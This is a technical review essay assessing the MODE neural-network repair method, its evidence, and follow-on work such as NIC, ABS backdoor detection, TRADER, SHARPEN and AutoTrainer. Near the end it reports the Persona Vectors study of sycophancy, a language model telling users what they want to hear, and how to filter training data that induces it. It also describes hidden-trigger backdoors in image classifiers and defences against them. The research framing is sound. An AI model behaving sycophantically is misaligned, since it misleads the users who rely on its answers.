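For the largest CIFAR-10 networks, the published accuracies support the shortage explanation. Ma's team took its five main CIFAR-10 networks from the GitHub repository *cifar 10 cnn*, which lists two networks with 20 million parameters that reach 95.19% and 95.60% after ordinary training on the full data. The team's two networks of that size scored between 84% and 88% before repair and between 91% and 93% after it. MODE made up more than half of the shortfall in most cases, but never all of it. Repair took between 9 hours 40 minutes and 12 hours 40 minutes, while the repository's author trained each network from scratch in about 22 hours, possibly on different hardware. An engineer who already had the held-back images and their labels might well prefer to train on everything, even if it took ten hours longer.

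The results for the smallest CIFAR-10 network are harder to explain. CIFAR-1 has 62,000 parameters, which matches LeNet, a simple early design. In the repository, LeNet reaches 58.48% accuracy with plain training on the full data. Ma and colleagues report 79% for CIFAR-1 after training on only 30% of the images, so they must have trained it differently, perhaps with the preprocessing and data augmentation that the repository also offers. They report that one repair with 2,000 images raised its accuracy to 92%, within four points of the accuracy of networks more than 300 times its size. This result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

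By contrast, the digit networks were surprisingly weak. No repaired network in the main test exceeded 94% accuracy on MNIST. Usman and colleagues tested their own repair method in 2021 on a digit classifier that they called low-quality, and it had 96.34% accuracy before repair. A digit network at 85% may have had too little training as well as too little data, in which case almost any sensible retraining could improve it. The weak results for GAN images and misclassified images are some evidence against this explanation, since those networks also had further training. But poor images can cancel out the benefit of extra training, so only random real images would be a fair test.

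The Fashion-MNIST results fit the MODE paper's view better. The repaired networks averaged about 93% accuracy, while the two that started out trained on the full data had 87.6% and 91.6%. These were different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Noise and damage to other labels

MODE used the test set to choose layers and decide when to stop, but this probably did little to inflate the main results. In 28 of the 40 repairs it stopped after one batch of 2,000 images, and in the other 12 after two, so it had few chances to stop when accuracy was high by chance. Sampling error is also small compared with the gains. With 600 or 700 test images per digit, an accuracy of 93% is uncertain by about two points either way. The face recogniser's result may be less certain, because its test set has only about 1,300 photographs, divided among many people, and the figure of 84% could be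 based on a small number of images of one person.

Retraining is a larger source of uncertainty. Two runs on the same images can give different networks, because the starting weights or the order of the images may differ. The main results aren't averaged over repeated runs and include no measure of spread. In the test on already accurate networks, Ma and colleagues averaged random selection over ten runs, but don't report doing the same for MODE. They also picked the worst label in each network. Some of those labels would have been unusually bad by chance, so they would have improved a little after any retraining.

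The claim that MODE repairs networks "without introducing new bugs" is based on the accuracy of the whole network, which can rise even when accuracy on some labels falls. On MNIST-1, overall accuracy rose from 88% to 93%, and accuracy on the buggy label rose from 74% to 94%. If the ten digits are equally common, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 89.6% to 92.9%. That average would be the same if one digit had fallen by ten percentage points and the other eight had each risen by five, and the fall would be a new bug by the paper's own definition.

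Retraining a network to fix one fault can make it less reliable on other labels. *Arachne* (2019), a paper on repairing networks by changing their weights directly, compares that approach with retraining. Retraining raised a Fashion-MNIST network's accuracy on its training data from 85.26% to 85.51%. It corrected more inputs than direct repair did, but it also caused more errors on inputs with non-target labels that the network had previously classified correctly. The experiment didn't test MODE, whose random images should offer some protection. Ma and colleagues would need to publish the accuracy for every label to show that this protection works.

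### Independent tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiment. The replication by fabriceyhc covers only MNIST. It includes the right kind of control, a copy of the network that receives random new data, but its description gives no accuracies. The programmer complained that layer selection was slow, which seems to conflict with the paper's estimate of seconds to a few minutes, but that estimate is for training one feature model, and a search may need several. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (2025) lists MODE but leaves it out of the 16 methods tested. The study favoured methods from 2019 to 2024 that the researchers could run or rebuild.

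Usman and colleagues ran MODE on two MNIST classifiers and averaged the results over ten runs. The weaker classifier's accuracy rose by 0.37 points from 96.34%, or about 37 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. The stronger one's accuracy fell by 0.40 points from 98.89%, and none of the ten runs improved it. Results varied from run to run.

The closest case in the MODE paper is MNIST-10, where accuracy rose 2.2 points from 95.2%. Usman and colleagues found a sixth of that gain at a similar starting accuracy. They don't say how they chose the layer or how many images they added. They also report only overall accuracy, which may have changed little even if a badly performing label improved, and their classifiers may have had no such label to repair. Even so, their results suggest that an engineer shouldn't expect much improvement from MODE on a network that already works well.

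The eyeglasses task provides another check. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), the full study of the debugging tool HUDD, uses the same collection of photographs as the MODE paper but a different network, and compares its results with MODE's published figures. The HUDD network started at 84% accuracy, close to the 83% that Ma and colleagues report for the over-fitting case. HUDD raised it to 97.04%, compared with 89% for MODE.

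But random selection reached 96.67% in the same study, and retraining on misclassified images reached 96.63%. Both are far above MODE's figure, so most of the difference must come from the network, the balance of the data or the training rather than from how HUDD selects images. The result for misclassified images also conflicts with Ma and colleagues' warning about them, although the HUDD team included the original training data when retraining, which should limit over-fitting.

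The random run used only 258 new images, duplicated to make 770, alongside 7,916 original ones. So few new images are unlikely to account for a rise of more than 12 points. The network had probably not finished learning from its original data, and most of the rise probably came from the extra training. Ma and colleagues' eyeglasses network may have been different, since random images improved it by only one or two points overall.

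## What Ma and other researchers did with the idea

After MODE, Ma helped build several more tools that look for faults inside neural networks. These tools also read a network's internal values, but they apply the method to attacks, text and the training process, and none of them selects images by heat map.

### Detecting attacks from internal values

The first tool detected adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly so that a network misclassifies them. In *NIC*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019) objected that existing defences worked against specific attacks and often required advance knowledge of them. NIC learns rules, called invariants, that a network's internal values follow on ordinary inputs, and flags any input that breaks them. Programmers do something similar when they check that an account balance equals deposits minus withdrawals.

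NIC reuses the idea of MODE's feature models to get a provisional answer from each layer. For an ordinary picture of a 7, the answer might be 1 in the early layers and 7 from then on. If the answer for an altered picture is 7 until the last layers and then changes to 3, that path is unusual, and NIC can reject the picture without any information about how the attacker made it. NIC doesn't change the network, so it detects a fault but doesn't repair it. Ma's dissertation presents NIC's invariants as a form of provenance for deep learning, and its abstract doesn't mention MODE.

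The group also built a defence against the hidden-trigger attack it had published in 2018. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) sets a neuron to different levels and checks how the network's outputs change. If raising the neuron's level pushes the network towards one label whatever the picture shows, the neuron is suspect. Because a harmless neuron might also strongly favour one label, ABS then tries to reconstruct a trigger that would exploit the suspect neuron. It detected over 90% of the tampered networks in most tests, using a single example of each label.

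ABS tests features more directly than MODE does. A heat map shows which features are associated with a wrong answer, whereas ABS changes a feature and observes what happens. Later work on triggers returned to subtraction. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue dissertation, describes a differencing method that separates the features of a complex trigger from natural ones.

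Security also attracted more money than repair. The curriculum vitae of Ma's former adviser, Zhang (2024), lists $3.15 million from IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, for a project named after ABS. Zhang's team came first in 13 of the 18 rounds of IARPA's contest for finding backdoors. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Purdue $500,000 for MODE's programme, starting in October 2019 under award 1910300. NSF's summary of the award describes debuggers that would work much as MODE does.

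### Comparing runs of a text network

MODE needs inputs of a fixed size, such as images. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time, using each word to update its state, a list of numbers that holds information about what it has read so far. A 40-word review therefore produces 40 states, which MODE cannot compare. In *TRADER*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2020) compared whole sequences of states, which they call traces.

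One of their examples is a comment from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers: "Also, JodaTime makes calculations with time much simpler". Its correct label was positive, but the network called it neutral, and its state went wrong at the word "much". To find such steps, TRADER fits two simple linear models to traces from validation texts. One model learns from texts that the network classified correctly, and the other from texts that it misclassified. Each predicts the network's output from its state at a single step. TRADER then runs both models on the misclassified texts and collects the steps where they disagree. It scores each position *i* in the state as

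$$d_i = \left|\,P_i\,(w_i^{\text{right}} - w_i^{\text{wrong}})\,\right|$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>* is the sum of that position's values over all the collected steps, and the two *w<sub>i</sub>* are the weights that the two models give it. Suppose two positions have sums of 4 and 5, and their weights differ by 0.8 and 0.05. They score 3.2 and 0.25, so the first is the likelier fault. (TRADER adds the values before it takes the absolute value, so a position that swings between positive and negative could cancel out and escape notice.)

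To repair the network, TRADER changes the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Developers usually use third-party embeddings, which can be poor. In one widely used set, "little" was the third-closest word to "great". TRADER adds small random disturbances at the faulty positions and adjusts the embeddings until the disturbances hardly affect the output. It then keeps the new embeddings fixed while it retrains the network.

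Tao and colleagues tested 135 networks and report an average gain of 5.37 percentage points, against 0.6 for an existing method. The unrepaired networks had trained on the validation texts as well, so TRADER had no advantage in data. But the average hides large differences between the five datasets, as their published accuracies show:

| Dataset | Test texts | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
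| App reviews | 34 | 13.1 |
| JIRA (software issue comments) | about 90 | 4.9 |
| Stack Overflow | 150 | 2.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 3.4 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | about 595,000 | 3.0 |

Nearly half of the total gain comes from the app reviews, where getting one more review right raises accuracy by about three points. Tao and colleagues say they averaged ten runs, but every accuracy they report for the app reviews matches a whole number of correct answers out of 34, which an average of ten runs would seldom do. The two large datasets, IMDB and Yelp, are a better guide. Much of the gain on them comes from the simplest type of recurrent network. The two more capable types, LSTM and GRU, gained about one point on IMDB and two on Yelp.

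TRADER's evaluation includes a test that MODE's lacks. Tao and colleagues also ran the repair without the diagnosis, disturbing every position instead of only the faulty ones. In one network for app reviews, this lowered accuracy from 68% to 50%, while the targeted repair raised it to 74%. On Yelp, however, LSTM and GRU networks gained about 1.8 points when TRADER disturbed every position and 2.0 when it disturbed only the faulty ones, so most of that improvement came from the general hardening of the embeddings rather than the diagnosis.

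### Repairing a network without new data

Ma and colleagues built MODE on the premise that engineers can't easily fix a network by modifying it directly, and so must give it more data. TRADER had already moved away from adding data, since it retrains on the original texts. Other researchers have gone further by altering the faulty parts of a finished network. Arachne searches for better values for a small set of suspect weights. IDNN (2024) isolates faulty neurons and freezes their outputs. A third approach treats repair as a mathematical problem with constraints, which can guarantee a correct patch but is hard to apply to large networks.

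*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SHARPEN, a recent method designed to remove backdoors, resist adversarial inputs and reduce unfairness. Much like MODE, it starts with a comparison. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output in a faulty case and in a good one, and identifies the neurons with the largest differences as the likely source of the fault. An evolutionary search then tries many small changes to their weights and keeps those that reduce the fault without lowering accuracy elsewhere.

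In the backdoor tests on VGG13, a mid-sized image classifier, SHARPEN cut the attack's success rate by 98.73% on average and reduced accuracy by 0.95%. It took about three minutes to locate and repair the fault in the larger VGG16, while CARE, an earlier method that also searches for new weights, took almost eleven hours. Direct repair can seriously damage a model. AI-Lancet, another repair method, reduced accuracy by 71.64% in one test.

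Sun and colleagues also compared SHARPEN with IDNN on networks that predict income and creditworthiness, aiming to make the predictions depend less on attributes such as gender and age. SHARPEN reduced unfairness by 78% on average and accuracy by 1.84%. IDNN reduced unfairness by about 68% and accuracy by 3.97%, though it did slightly better on gender in the income data.

These results weaken MODE's premise. A search algorithm can work without an interpretation of each neuron, because it can measure whether each change helps. But Sun and colleagues studied different faults from the ones MODE addresses. A backdoor is a specific misbehaviour that someone added to a working network, so removing it may be much easier than teaching a network to recognise a style of handwriting that wasn't in its training data. In the backdoor tests, SHARPEN also found the suspect neurons by comparing the tampered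 network with the clean version from before the attack, but an engineer who still had that version could use it instead of repairing the tampered one.

Direct repair saves on retraining, but it needs data too. SHARPEN used 1,000 labelled images to remove each backdoor, because its search has to check every candidate change against examples. For the kind of fault MODE addresses, the closest evidence is still Arachne's comparison with retraining, in which direct repair fixed fewer errors but also introduced fewer new ones.

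### Faults in the training process

MODE also assumes that the fault lies in the training data. If a programmer has set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) far too high, a label may have low accuracy on both training and test data. MODE would diagnose under-fitting and select more images, and the programmer would retrain with the same bad setting.

In *AutoTrainer* (2021), Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, including Ma, name MODE as an example of a post-training technique, which starts only after training has finished. They argue that many faults show up much earlier, so engineers waste time and computing power when they finish training a bad network.

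AutoTrainer checks a network at intervals during training for five problems. Gradients can grow out of control, or shrink almost to zero in the early layers, so that the weights there hardly change. Neurons can "die", meaning they output zero and stop learning. The error can swing up and down without settling, or fall too slowly. When AutoTrainer finds one of these problems, it tries standard remedies in turn. For a swinging error, it can change the starting weights, use larger batches, lower the learning rate or switch to a different training algorithm.

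AutoTrainer found 316 problems in 262 of 495 networks and repaired 309 of the problems, or 97.78%. Average test accuracy rose from 32% to 80%. The repair count slightly overstates AutoTrainer's success, because it treats a problem as solved if a different one appears during the repair. Even so, it fixed 97.33% of the affected networks.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 34-layer digit classifier 100 times, with the same script and 50,000 images. In 80 runs many neurons died, and training accuracy averaged 11%, little better than guessing. In the other 20 it averaged 85%. After AutoTrainer's repairs it reached 93%, without any new images. The difference between 11% and 85% came from chance events such as the random starting weights. MODE's digit and clothing networks also averaged 85% before repair, so it would have been useful to know whether changing the training settings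 could have improved them too.

AutoTrainer can't replace MODE, though. The five problems it detects usually harm the whole network, and a network that trains smoothly can still do badly on one label. An engineer could sensibly run AutoTrainer first, then use MODE if the network still did badly on a label.

Other researchers have tried to trace faults back to the program that builds and trains the network. *DeepLocalize*, by Wardat, Le and Rajan, inserts probes into the program to record the values that pass between layers, and looks for trends that point to a mistake. DeepFD, which Cao and colleagues published in 2022, learns from examples how different mistakes show up during training. It correctly diagnosed 52% of the faulty programs in its tests.

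DEFault, the tool in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), first uses measurements from training to decide what category of fault a program has. It then examines the program's design, such as the types of layer, to narrow down the cause. Its developers used about 14,500 programs to train and evaluate it. Wardat's group at Oakland University and a partner group at Tulane have about $600,000 from NSF to continue work on fault localization for three years, according to *NSF Funds Our Work on Fault Localization for Deep Learning*. Oakland's share starts in June 2026, according to NSF's data.

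### Choosing data for language models

Retraining a large language model to fix one fault can easily damage abilities that worked before. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026), an overview from Rajan's research group, describes a 2025 method called IRepair that limits the repair to the part of the model most responsible for the error. In tests on reducing toxic output, IRepair corrected more errors than the standard approach and disturbed the rest of the model far less.

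Ma has returned to selecting training examples. STAFF, which Ma co-wrote for the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, chooses a small set of examples for fine-tuning a language model on a particular task. It first scores every example by the size of the gradient it produces in a smaller model from the same family. It then checks some of those scores on the large model and takes more examples from the groups that matter most to that model. This reduced the overhead of selection by up to 70.5% compared with earlier methods. MODE had rejected gradients as a guide to which features matter, but STAFF uses them to estimate how much the model still has to learn from an example, not to diagnose a particular fault.

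A closer likeness to MODE's calculation comes from researchers working with Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude. In *Persona Vectors*, published in 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for internal patterns that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They prompt a model to give sycophantic answers and ordinary ones, average the neuron values in one layer for each group, and subtract:

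$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

The result, *v*, is the persona vector. It has the same form as a differential heat map built from average neuron values, as Stipnieks and Busch's are. The arithmetic is similar, but there is no sign that one method led to the other.

Both methods then use a dot product to score possible training data, but Chen and colleagues first subtract what the model would have done anyway. For a prompt with a training answer *y*, they have the model write its own answer, *y′*, and calculate

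$$\text{score} = \big(h(y) - h(y')\big)\cdot\frac{v}{|v|}$$

where *h* is the average of the neuron values over an answer. Here is an invented example with two neurons, in which *v*/|*v*| is (0.6, 0.8):

| | Training answer | Model's own answer | Score without subtraction | Score with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Example B | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.9, 1.6) | 2.4 | −0.02 |

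A score like MODE's would rank the two examples equally. But the model already gives much the same answer to B's prompt, so training on B should change it very little, while training on A would push it towards the trait. An engineer can therefore remove examples like A before training. MODE has no baseline like the model's own answer, so it can select kinds of images the network already handles well.

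Chen and colleagues also ran a comparison missing from MODE's main experiments. They fine-tuned separate models on high-scoring, low-scoring and random examples from the same collection of real conversations. The high-scoring examples produced more of the unwanted trait than the random ones. Their method can require a lot of computation for a large dataset, because the model must write its own answer to every prompt in the training data.
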